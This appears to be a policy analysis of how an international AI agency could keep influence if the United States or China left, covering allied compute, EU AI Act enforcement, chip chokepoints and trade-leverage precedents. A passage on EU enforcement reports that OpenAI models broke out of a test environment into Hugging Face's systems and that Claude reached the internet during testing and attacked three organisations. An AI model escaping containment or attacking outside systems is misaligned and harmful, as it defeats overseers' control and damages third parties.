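Under MIRI's two-member council, a leading state could do some of this damage with its veto alone. It could stop the council from tightening the training limits, though it could not loosen them without the other member's consent. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could lower a limit without the council's approval, but only for 30 days. If research continued despite the draft's ban, better algorithms would let developers build more and more capable models within an unchanged limit.

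### The shipping vote

A fight over shipping emissions suggests that a state's share of an activity can be a poor measure of its power over the rules, although people arguing about exit tend to use it as one. Ships under the American flag make up only about 1% of the world's merchant tonnage, yet the United States helped to stop a climate plan that most voting governments had supported six months before.

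The Net-Zero Framework of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body for shipping, would set targets for emissions from ships' fuel and require ships that missed them to pay into a fund. The American delegation walked out of the talks in April 2025 and urged other governments to reconsider. They approved the framework anyway, by 63 votes to 16, according to Schuler (2025), in *Industry Voices Disappointment and Concern as IMO Postpones Global Shipping Carbon Tax*.

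The framework still needed formal adoption at a meeting in October. Before the meeting, the US government threatened to impose port access and visa restrictions, sanctions, penalties and port fees on countries that backed it (Beveridge & Diamond, *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*, 2025). Saudi Arabia then proposed to adjourn for a year. The motion needed a simple majority and passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions (Riviera, *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*).

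Several large shipping nations had changed position. CIMAC, an engine industry association, reports in *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* that China and India voted to postpone, while Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus abstained. If all six had voted to continue, the vote would have tied 55–55 and the motion to postpone would have failed.

Formal power over shipping depends partly on tonnage. States with half of the world's merchant fleet can block amendments to the pollution treaty, which the framework would change. The American fleet is far too small to give Washington much power under that rule. Its leverage came instead from American ports and the American market, which shipowners of every nationality want to reach.

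The United States was only partly responsible for the outcome. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers had their own reasons to oppose the plan, and some governments may already have had doubts about its cost that American pressure merely brought out. Still, the sequence of events suggests that the American threats had more effect than the walkout. The framework went ahead despite the walkout in April, but after the threats in October, enough governments changed their positions to stop it.

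The postponement lasted more than a year. On 1 May 2026 the State Department claimed that American diplomats had succeeded in "forcing the organization to negotiate on alternative proposals" without a carbon tax (Pigott (2026), in *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax*). That claim was premature, since the framework came through another round of talks in September largely intact (Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*).

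The framework's supporters made further concessions in December. Most countries, now including China, still backed it, but they did not put it to a vote. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the outline they accepted as the basis for further talks. The outline replaces the two sets of emissions targets with a single set that would split at a date not yet fixed. Companies that missed the targets could invest in cleaner shipping projects, and perhaps earn a return, instead of paying into the fund.

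The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing the matter at the expense of unity could make the later work on guidelines and certification harder (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Negotiations on the new text will resume in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

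The United States remained a member of the IMO while making its threats, but it could also have threatened port fees and visa restrictions as a non-member. If it left an AI agency, it could use similar threats against the countries that stayed, including allies that rely on its market and its military protection. The agency would then keep at most the 28% of AI compute outside the United States. Some of the remaining governments might leave under pressure, and others might stay and vote for weaker rules.

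## What allied states could bring: computing power and markets

If the United States or China left an AI agency, the remaining member countries would still host some of the world's AI compute, and their citizens, companies and public bodies would still buy AI products. The compute could restore some of the lost coverage, and the customers could give the agency influence over companies based outside its member countries.

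### Who hosts the rest of the compute

About 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, spread over many countries. Europe has roughly 5% of the world total, down from 6% or 7% in early 2025, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future with AI. Most of Europe's compute is in the Nordic countries.

Europe 2031 measures compute by the power capacity of AI data centres. It forecasts that the world total will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. Europe would then have almost 21 gigawatts, more than a third of it in France. Its share would rise to 8% in 2028, then fall back to just over 5% as other regions built faster. Countries outside Europe, the United States and China would have about 11%. The forecast lists gigawatt-scale projects in six of them.

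| Country | Announced sites | Total |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW | 5 GW |
| India | 3 GW, 1 GW, 1 GW | 5 GW |
| South Korea | 3 GW, 1 GW | 4 GW |
| Canada | 2.4 GW, 1.2 GW | 3.6 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.5 GW, 1 GW, 1 GW | 3.5 GW |
| Brazil | 1.5 GW, 1 GW | 2.5 GW |

These sites total almost 24 gigawatts, more than the forecast for all of Europe. But 11% of 370 gigawatts is about 41, so another 17 would have to come from smaller sites, in countries such as Australia, Malaysia and Japan, or from unannounced projects. Some of the announced sites may never open, and the largest projects are the most likely to have problems.

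On this forecast, countries other than the United States and China would have about 16% of the world's AI compute in 2031. Epoch AI's customs data puts their share at 18% today, but the two figures use different units, so the share may not be falling. Neither figure suggests that allied compute will soon replace the American share, which the forecast still puts at a little under 70% in 2031. China would have about 15%, but this overstates its position because its chips need more power for the same work.

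Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious path, in which Europe's share reaches 15% by 2031. About nine points of the increase would come from the American share, because chipmakers are already producing close to the maximum and the chips sent to Europe would otherwise go to American data centres. If the United States left a universal agency in that world, coverage would be about 40%, compared with 31% on the default forecast. Most of the extra capacity would not arrive until 2030 or 2031, even if European governments had committed to it in 2026.

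### Hosting compute and controlling it

An agency could inspect the full 18% regardless of American ownership, as long as the host countries remain members, because inspectors mainly need the host government's permission.

Who owns the chips matters much more if members want to use them, for example to test models on a large scale or train their own. They would need the owner's consent, and many of the owners are American. Chatham House describes EU countries as "overwhelmingly dependent on US hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) for cloud services and frontier models. Liu (2026) points out in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that the US Cloud Act can also reach data held on US-owned servers in other countries.

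Even "sovereign AI" projects are less independent than the name suggests. Nvidia uses the term for computing investments that foreign governments support in their national interest. These projects accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI found that companies appeared to own most of them.

Locally owned projects still depend on American chips. Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI for robots and factories, has investment from 44 companies and organisations. It plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which leaves it exposed to US jurisdiction, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The US government could refuse to license later purchases or attach conditions to them. Chips already in Japan would keep working but would be out of date within a few years.

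Kazakhstan's first national supercomputer, for example, which runs on Nvidia chips, started late because the government was waiting for an American export licence, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the London defence think tank RUSI.

The United Arab Emirates tied itself closely to the United States in return for access to American models and investment in its data centres. Chatham House considers it a valued partner, but one that depends on US technology. The country may host one of the largest shares of allied compute by 2031, but it would have strong reasons to leave the agency if Washington had left and wanted others to do the same.

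### What pooling resources could buy

Restoring coverage takes a lot of compute because coverage is a share of the world total. Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. The American share was 72%, or 14.4 million, which leaves 5.6 million for everyone else. If the United States left a universal agency, the other members would need another 8.8 million to cover half of the world's compute, even if American companies added none. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues used, the chips alone would cost about $275 billion.

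Europe's main programme is much smaller. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", or very large data centres. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings compares this €30 billion (about $35 billion) with the more than $700 billion that five American companies may invest in 2026 alone.

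Spending all €30 billion on chips at the same price would buy about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Coverage after an American exit would rise from 28% to about 32%, again assuming that American companies added no computing power. The first gigafactories should open around the middle of 2028, and by then the American companies will have added far more.

A frontier project needs much less compute than this, because the amount a training run requires doesn't depend on the world total. If Noetra's Rubin chips were only as good as Nvidia's older B300s, its cluster would have about 69,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run at Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks. But at the end of 2025, OpenAI was already using about 25 times as much compute as Noetra's planned cluster would provide, and a project needs compute for many experiments and several generations of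 models to stay at the frontier.

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool money, data and computing for industrial AI rather than try to match the United States. The proposal focuses particularly on hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Even this plan would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while European and national programmes can currently provide tens of billions.

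Public purchasing could fill some of the gap. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building work. If they committed 1% of that to jointly developed AI, that would be €20 billion a year, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender. Brookings proposes that governments sign binding orders, as they did for Airbus, so that companies could borrow against future sales. It contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project. Gaia-X had no single organisation responsible for delivering a product, and it spent years on standards without producing a serious competitor to the American companies.

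A frontier project run by the member states would add little to the agency's coverage, because the American laboratories would remain outside the agency. But it would give the agency access to people who knew how to build frontier models. Members would also have their own models to use if Washington cut off American ones, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026. However, the project would add a competitor to a race that the agency might be trying to slow, and a treaty like MIRI's would forbid it.

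Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises countries such as Britain and Japan against building their own frontier models, because catching up with the United States looks too hard. It suggests that they host data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access to the models. The proposal is meant to protect these countries' prosperity and security, but it would also help an agency by putting more frontier compute on members' territory. American companies would pay for much of that compute. Washington might see the danger in this, though, and refuse to let its companies build abroad on those terms.

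### After a Chinese exit

If China left, most allied compute holders would probably stay in the agency with the United States. Together they would have 90% of the world's compute, so the agency would have little need to build more. Losing influence over Chinese developers would be the harder problem.

Chinese developers rent perhaps a third of the compute available to them from clouds abroad. Allied members could therefore help by requiring their cloud companies to report large training runs and refuse customers who would not follow the agency's safety rules.

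This would work only if the countries hosting the chips were members. Chinese developers could also move their most sensitive work home and use foreign clouds to serve customers, though that would still put them at a disadvantage because China is short of chips. The agency would have more influence over Chinese companies than one would infer from the 90% coverage figure, but it could not inspect a training run in Inner Mongolia.

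### After an American exit

An American exit would force allied governments to choose between the agency and their main technology supplier. The United States has already begun to organise many of them through Pax Silica, a group it leads that aims to secure supplies of the minerals, energy and chips needed for AI. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded it with the United States in December 2025. By August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026).

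Pax Silica's members include most of the important allied holders of compute. The European Commission signed the declaration on behalf of the EU on 25 June. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signing as a contribution to Europe's own technological sovereignty. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), published that month, also lists India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as members, but not Canada, Saudi Arabia or Brazil.

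In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries. The text reproduced by The Jerusalem Post included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The drafters warned that countries could not belong to Pax Silica while also joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". A US official told Reuters that the purpose was to stop countries from doing both. The immediate concern was Kazakhstan, which had joined both Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

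The draft had no date, Reuters could not establish when officials would send it, and the State Department would not comment. RUSI reported on 22 October that Kazakhstan still belonged to both groups. The letter is therefore evidence of what some American officials wanted, but Washington may never have carried out the threat.

The draft's wording would be a problem for an agency that the United States had left. Brookings notes that the draft never mentions China, so American officials could apply it to any independent effort by middle powers. An inspection agency that wanted to regulate American companies would be an obvious target. Its members might have to choose between the agency and the investment opportunities that come with Pax Silica.

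Some governments might still decide to stay. They were reminded by the June shutdown of Anthropic's models that American technology could disappear with little notice. Former US official Saif Khan predicted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world would, at least on the margin, prefer Chinese open-weight models. But China may not be a dependable alternative, because Beijing is considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading models, according to the same Reuters report.

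On the default forecast for 2031, the agency's coverage after an American exit would be about 31% if every other country stayed, 20% if only Europe and China did, and 5% if only Europe did. Members could not make up the lost coverage by building a few data centres.

### Rules that follow the sale

A government can regulate a product sold on its territory even if the company that makes it is abroad. Japanese carmakers have to meet European safety standards to sell cars in Europe, whether or not Japan has the same standards. AI rules can work the same way. Europe has about a quarter of the world's economic output but only about 5% of its AI compute, so it has more influence through its market than through its computing power.

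The EU already uses this influence through its AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order developers to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, and it can fine a company for refusing to answer a request for information (The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

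Some of these duties begin before a model goes on sale. Developers must notify the European Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and they must assess and reduce the serious risks it could cause. The Commission says that most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice on how to do this, and that its AI Office has been in technical discussions with them since 2025.

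A fine alone may not deter a large developer. A fine capped at 3% of turnover would cost a company with $50 billion in annual sales at most $1.5 billion, a tenth of what Anthropic's deal to rent xAI's data centres could cost in a year. Losing access to European customers would hurt the developer much more, but it would also hurt those customers. A hospital or software company that had built its systems around the developer's model would have to replace it.

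The first serious use of these powers concerns OpenAI and Anthropic (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the attacks had affected any organisations in the EU.

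Both companies answered. The Commission was still assessing their replies in early December, and Bloomberg reported that it might open formal investigations that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission got two American laboratories to answer questions about what had happened inside them, even though the United States belongs to no agency that could have asked these questions. It has not yet shown that it can make either laboratory change its behaviour.

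### How much a market can demand

Europe is unusual in having such powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared rules in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally required developers to evaluate their own models. Japan, India or Brazil could add a great deal to an agency's market power, but they would have to pass new laws first.

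Enforcement also requires people who understand the models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which the policy group Pour Demain judged the EU AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An international agency could share such staff among many governments, which might be one of its most useful jobs if the United States or China left.

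Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether European AI rules would do much for people elsewhere. EU privacy law spread because companies rebuilt their data systems to comply and had little reason to maintain a weaker version for other countries. One side argues that AI companies can sell the same model everywhere and provide extra documents only in Europe. The other side points out that, under the EU's code of practice, developers are expected to build safety measures into the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would be expensive. The second argument seems stronger for the dangers that most concern an agency. If Europe requires a developer to train a model not to help with biological weapons, the developer has little reason to sell a more dangerous version in Canada. A requirement to publish a risk assessment is much easier to confine to Europe.

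How strict a rule a company will accept depends on how much profit it makes in member states. An American developer that makes $15 of profit there, for example, would run $2 safety tests to keep that business. But it would give up the business rather than accept a limit on training that let competitors overtake it and eventually cost it $40. Access to members' markets could therefore support an agency that sets safety standards, but probably couldn't enforce a halt.

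If China left, the agency could use access to the American market as leverage, along with access to allied markets. Chinese developers would have to meet the agency's standards to sell to most of the world's richest customers. Fines would still have little effect on companies that mainly give their models away.

### Barring imports from uncertified countries

The certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 would apply more pressure. Their International AI Organisation would check whether each country supervised its AI developers properly. Members would ban imports from uncertified countries if the goods were made using AI. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries.

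The idea comes from aviation. The US aviation regulator checks whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to international standards. If a government falls short, its airlines cannot start new services to the United States, which gives them a good reason to press the government to improve its supervision.

Unlike the AI Act, Trager's scheme would certify whole countries. If the United States left the agency, OpenAI could still sell in Europe under the Act by meeting European standards. Under the certification scheme, it would lose that market however careful it was, because the United States would no longer be certified. American companies would have a strong reason to lobby Washington to return, but being safer than its competitors would not improve a developer's access to that market.

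In aviation sanctions, a rich country usually threatens to exclude the airlines of a poorer one that wants access to its market. If the United States left the agency, the remaining members would be trying to exclude the world's largest economy. AI now contributes to so much software, engineering and office work that a strict ban could cover most American exports. Few governments would accept that disruption to punish a lapse in AI supervision. Members could limit the ban to AI models and the services built directly on them. This would be easier to enforce and cost members less, but it would put less pressure on Washington.

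### Models that nobody sells

Market rules would not cover a model that a company keeps for itself. The company could use its best model to write code, design chips and develop the next generation, while selling a weaker one that passed every test. If the stronger model posed the main danger, testing the weaker one would not address it.

The current European case involves a similar problem. The AI Act exempts research, and the attacks happened while the companies were testing their models. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers have therefore questioned whether the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

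Members could avoid this dispute by making permission to sell any model depend on how the company handled all its models, including those it used only internally. A developer that wanted European customers would then have to disclose its strongest systems and let inspectors see its safety tests. This would let the agency see work done in countries that had left, but only at companies that needed members' markets. A military laboratory, or a company that expected to profit more from an internal superintelligence than from selling chatbots, would have little reason to cooperate.

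The home government could also forbid cooperation. If Washington decided that frontier models were national security secrets, OpenAI might face prosecution for showing one to an international inspector. The company would then lose its European business even if it wanted to cooperate. Members would be in a dispute with the US government, which can retaliate in ways a company cannot.

The United States is already resisting milder rules. In February 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio ordered American diplomats to lobby against foreign limits on how US technology companies handle data, according to a cable that Reuters saw and The Jerusalem Post described. Brookings expects even a cooperative middle-power AI project could lead to threats over chip licences, cloud contracts, security ties or tariffs on semiconductors. China could also retaliate after its own exit, since it has near-monopolies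 in some critical minerals and used them against the United States in the recent tariff war.

### The global minimum tax

Taxation is a useful test because governments recently tried to write rules that would still work if a major country stayed out. In October 2021 more than 130 countries, including the United States, agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue of €750 million or more should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operated.

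Suppose an American group earns $1 billion in a tax haven and pays no tax there. Under a 15% minimum tax, it owes $150 million. The haven can collect this first, and if it does not, the United States can. If neither does, the undertaxed profits rule lets other countries where the group operates collect the money and divide it according to their shares of the group's employees and physical property. If Germany's share is 60% and South Korea's is 40%, Germany gets $90 million and South Korea $60 million.

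This gave countries a reason to join. A government that stayed out could not protect its companies from the tax, and other governments would receive the revenue. Britain, South Korea and most EU countries began to apply the backstop in 2025.

Congress had never adopted the rules. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States unless Congress acted. He told the Treasury to prepare measures against countries whose taxes reached American companies in this way. In May the House passed a bill that would have raised US taxes on investors and companies from those countries, by five percentage points at first and eventually by 20.

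The threat of a retaliatory tax worked before it became law. In late June the other members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, agreed to exempt American multinationals from the parent-company rule and the backstop, and Congress dropped the tax. More than 145 countries adopted the exemption in January 2026. Countries can still collect a minimum tax on the profits an American multinational earns within their borders.

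The members had designed the backstop for countries that stayed out, but they gave it up within months when the United States stayed out. They still kept the minimum tax for other countries' companies and the power to tax American subsidiaries operating in their countries. An AI agency might fare similarly after an American exit. Members could probably defend safety tests for models used on their own territory, but they would find it much harder to use their markets to control training runs in the United States.

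Regulating AI differs from taxing companies in ways that could weaken or strengthen members' position. A tax office can collect money from a local subsidiary without help from the company's headquarters, but an AI regulator needs access to models and records that may exist only in the United States. Members also depend on American AI for their own hospitals, offices and armed forces, so Washington could retaliate by cutting off their access to it.

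The tax exemption, however, was easier for other governments to accept because the United States had its own minimum taxes, which they could treat as roughly equivalent. They would have more trouble justifying an exemption for American AI developers if Washington had no comparable safety rules. Voters are also likely to be less alarmed by lost tax revenue than by an AI agent that hacks a hospital. A government that had just suffered such an attack might accept tariffs that it would not have risked over corporate tax. Whether the Commission investigates OpenAI and Anthropic will be an early sign of how much American pressure Europe is willing to withstand.

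## Whether chokepoint states could make up the loss

Members that cannot outbuild a departing state or shut it out of their markets might still be able to cut off its chip supply. The main chokepoint states are Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany. If they refused to supply the United States or China after it left, that country's share of the world's AI compute would shrink, but inspectors would still have no way into its data centres.

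### The suppliers behind one chip

To make a chip, a factory coats a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, with photoresist, a chemical that hardens or softens under light. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto the coating. The factory then washes away the soft parts, etches the silicon underneath and repeats the process for the next layer. Three Japanese companies, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, dominate the supply of photoresist, according to ORF Middle East, a branch of an Indian think tank.

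Printing smaller circuits requires light with a shorter wavelength. The best AI chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* explains why they are so hard to copy. A laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second, twice each, and heats them to 220,000 degrees Celsius so that they give off EUV light. Trumpf, a German company, makes the laser, and ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors that only Germany's Zeiss can make. ASML produces about 70 of the machines a year.

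TSMC uses them in Taiwan to make processors for Nvidia, Google and others. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that supply it with data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC then packages the processor and memory together.

Some of these steps have much less spare capacity than others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that in late 2025 the four leading American designers of AI chips took nearly all the world's HBM and 80% to 85% of TSMC's advanced packaging. They took only about 11% of the most advanced processor wafers, because phones and personal computers use those too. All three memory makers are effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

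A refusal to supply memory would hurt within months, since buyers have no other suppliers. A refusal to sell lithography machines would take longer to have an effect, because chip factories could keep using the ones they have, at least until they needed ASML's engineers to repair them. Most American AI chips are made in Taiwan, so after a US exit the Dutch could do little by themselves except slow the construction of replacement factories in America, whereas Taiwan and South Korea could cut off the supply of chips.

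The United States is trying to reduce this dependence, but in 2025 the chips from TSMC's new factory in Arizona still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) thought the United States was unlikely to achieve any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

### New chips and installed ones

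An embargo stops new chips from arriving but leaves the installed ones running. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute and the departing state has 72 of them, the share the United States has now. Suppose also that the world total would normally grow 3.3-fold in a year, a little faster than it did in 2025, which would add 230 units.

If other countries take all 230 units of new chips, the departing state's share will fall from 72% to 22% by the end of the year, or 72 units out of 330. This assumes that the factories can keep running at full speed after losing their biggest customers, and that the departing state does nothing in response.

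The United States could do a great deal in return, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips and supply much of the software and equipment that other companies need to design and make chips. If it withdrew all of this and world output fell to a quarter of the planned amount, other countries would gain only 57.5 units, and the American share after a year would be 72 of 157.5 units, or 46%.

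| What happens during the year | Departing state's compute | World's compute | Departing state's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No embargo, and it takes 78% of new chips | 251 | 330 | 76% |
| Embargo, with production as planned | 72 | 330 | 22% |
| Embargo, with production at a quarter of plan | 72 | 157.5 | 46% |
| The same, but it makes 23 units at home | 95 | 180.5 | 53% |

The last row accounts for factories like the one in Arizona. If production elsewhere fell to a quarter of what was planned, the United States would need to make only 13.5 units at home to keep half of the world's compute, or about 6% of planned world production.

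The figure of a quarter is invented, and the true one could be higher or lower. Factories might keep running for months on spare parts and existing designs, then slow down as machines broke and designs aged. If output stayed at a quarter of the original plan for a second year, the departing state's share would drop to about 21%. Its retaliation would have delayed the effect of the embargo by roughly a year.

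The chips already installed in the United States would be just as dangerous if the country's share fell. If all 14.4 million H100-equivalents there were used for one training run for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, or 2,500 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Nobody could link every data centre, but a tenth of the chips would still be enough for a run far larger than GPT-4's.

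An embargo would therefore be more useful to an agency concerned about who dominates AI in three years than to one trying to prevent a dangerous training run within months. The chips a country already has would eventually wear out, but a government rushing to finish a training run would not need them for long.

### A seat for Taiwan

No embargo on AI chips would work without Taiwan, which lost its place in the United Nations to Beijing in 1971. MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands among the key players in its proposed agreement because of their hold on chip production. An agency open only to UN members would need a way to include Taiwan without making it a member.

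An AI agency with rules about trade in chips could plausibly admit Taiwan as an economy instead of a state. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in January 2002 as a "separate customs territory", three weeks after China joined, and it takes part in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum as "Chinese Taipei". Beijing tolerated both arrangements because neither treats Taiwan as a country.

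A side agreement would be easier still. The IAEA carries out inspections in Taiwan under one it signed with Taiwan and the United States in 1971. But that agreement relies on American backing, so a similar one would be at risk if the United States left the agency. The agency could also ask TSMC directly to report how many AI chips it packaged and who bought them. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through TSMC's packaging plants, so these reports would give inspectors a fairly complete count of new ones.

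Counting chips would demand much less of Taiwan than embargoing them. An embargo would require Taiwan's government to bar its most important company from serving that company's most important customers, perhaps on the orders of an agency in which Taiwan had no vote. Arrangements that give Taiwan less than full membership can also lapse when Beijing withdraws its consent. Taiwan attended the WHO's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, but the invitations stopped after it elected a president Beijing distrusted.

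If China left the agency, it could no longer object from inside to a Taiwanese seat, which the United States would probably support. If the United States left, Taiwan would find it almost impossible to meet a request to cut off chips to the only country likely to help defend it. The agency's most powerful member would then be China, which claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force.

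Even an embargo on China carries some danger for Taiwan. People have long hoped that the island's chip industry acts as a "silicon shield", because a war would cut off China's supply of chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that export controls weaken this protection. If China cannot buy the best chips anyway, it loses less if a war stops their production, and it might even gain if American AI companies lost more. They still think politics will matter most in any decision to invade, and China has many other reasons to avoid a war. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year (reported in Insurance Journal, 2026).

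### The American talks with the Dutch

ASML ought to give the Netherlands as much power over Washington as any small country could have. Dylan, a Harvard researcher who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this idea by interviewing senior former US and Dutch officials who took part in talks between 2022 and 2024 about ASML's sales to China.

China had been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019. The talks concerned an older type, DUV immersion machines, which can make chips with somewhat larger features. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own exports of 11 types of chipmaking equipment and asked its allies to do the same. The Dutch had a lot to lose, since ASML would make 70% of its DUV immersion sales to China in 2024.

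The two governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and the Netherlands began to require export licences for the most advanced DUV machines that June. It then granted licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over some less advanced Dutch machines if they contained any American content. The Netherlands adopted matching rules in September 2024.

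Dylan's interviews suggest that the two sides had agreed the timetable in advance, and that Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected the controls to work. The delay may therefore not be a sign of Dutch strength, although American officials had said publicly that they imposed their own controls first to win allied support. When American officials discovered how many machines ASML was shipping, they complained, and the Dutch revoked the licences for the best ones.

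The United States had a stronger tool, the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to foreign goods made with US technology. One former official called it a "pistol on the table". US officials chose not to use it until the end of 2024, mainly because President Biden wanted to work with allies instead of coercing them. Some also feared that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. No former US official mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason to wait.

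The United States had little to fear from the Dutch withholding ASML's machines, because ASML depends on the United States. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, gets their light source from California and relies on chips designed with American software. The Dutch could have done the Americans a lot of harm by stopping deliveries, but they would have wrecked ASML in the process.

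Former officials may remember themselves as bolder than they were. The Dutch never made a threat, so the talks don't show how Washington would have reacted to one. But if anything, the case probably overstates Dutch power, because Biden's commitment to alliances protected the Netherlands from harsher treatment. A US government that had just left an agency full of its allies might not be so restrained.

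Dylan concludes that a middle power has leverage over a leading power only if three things are true:

1. It controls something that the leading power cannot easily replace.
2. Losing that thing would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand retaliation for long enough to matter.

The Netherlands passed the first test and failed the other two.

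### China's rare earth controls

China came much closer to passing all three in 2025. Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need to make strong magnets for products such as electric motors and missiles. China does about 70% of the world's rare earth mining and 90% of its processing, and it makes 93% of the magnets, according to CSIS's *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025).

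In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths in response to President Trump's new tariffs. American manufacturers ran short and began shutting down production. A truce in May did not solve the problem because Chinese officials were slow to issue licences, and the two governments needed another deal in June. Around then Washington also allowed Nvidia to resume selling some chips to China. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was necessary to get the Chinese shipments moving again.

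The dispute escalated again in the autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China announced much wider controls, including its own version of the foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export magnets containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. Chinese officials would also review any exports of rare earths for advanced chips, memory or chipmaking equipment case by case.

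Trump threatened a 100% tariff, but the two governments de-escalated within weeks. The United States suspended the ownership rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and China suspended some of its controls for the same period, according to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025). Washington also dropped the planned tariff, Fortune (2025) reported. The truce covered China's October controls but left the April ones in place, according to China Briefing's *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* (2025).

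China has since renewed the pause only until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It has also put off until 27 January a ban on selling the United States gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). Such short extensions let Beijing bring the controls back quickly if trade talks go badly.

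Chen (2025), in *Analysing China’s 2025 Rare-Earth Export Controls*, attributes Beijing's confidence to a decade of preparation. The government had shut illegal mines and merged producers into a few large groups. Chinese factories could also buy much of what foreigners did not, so the industry could survive a loss of exports. The Netherlands has no comparable home market for lithography machines and, unlike China, relies on American troops for its defence.

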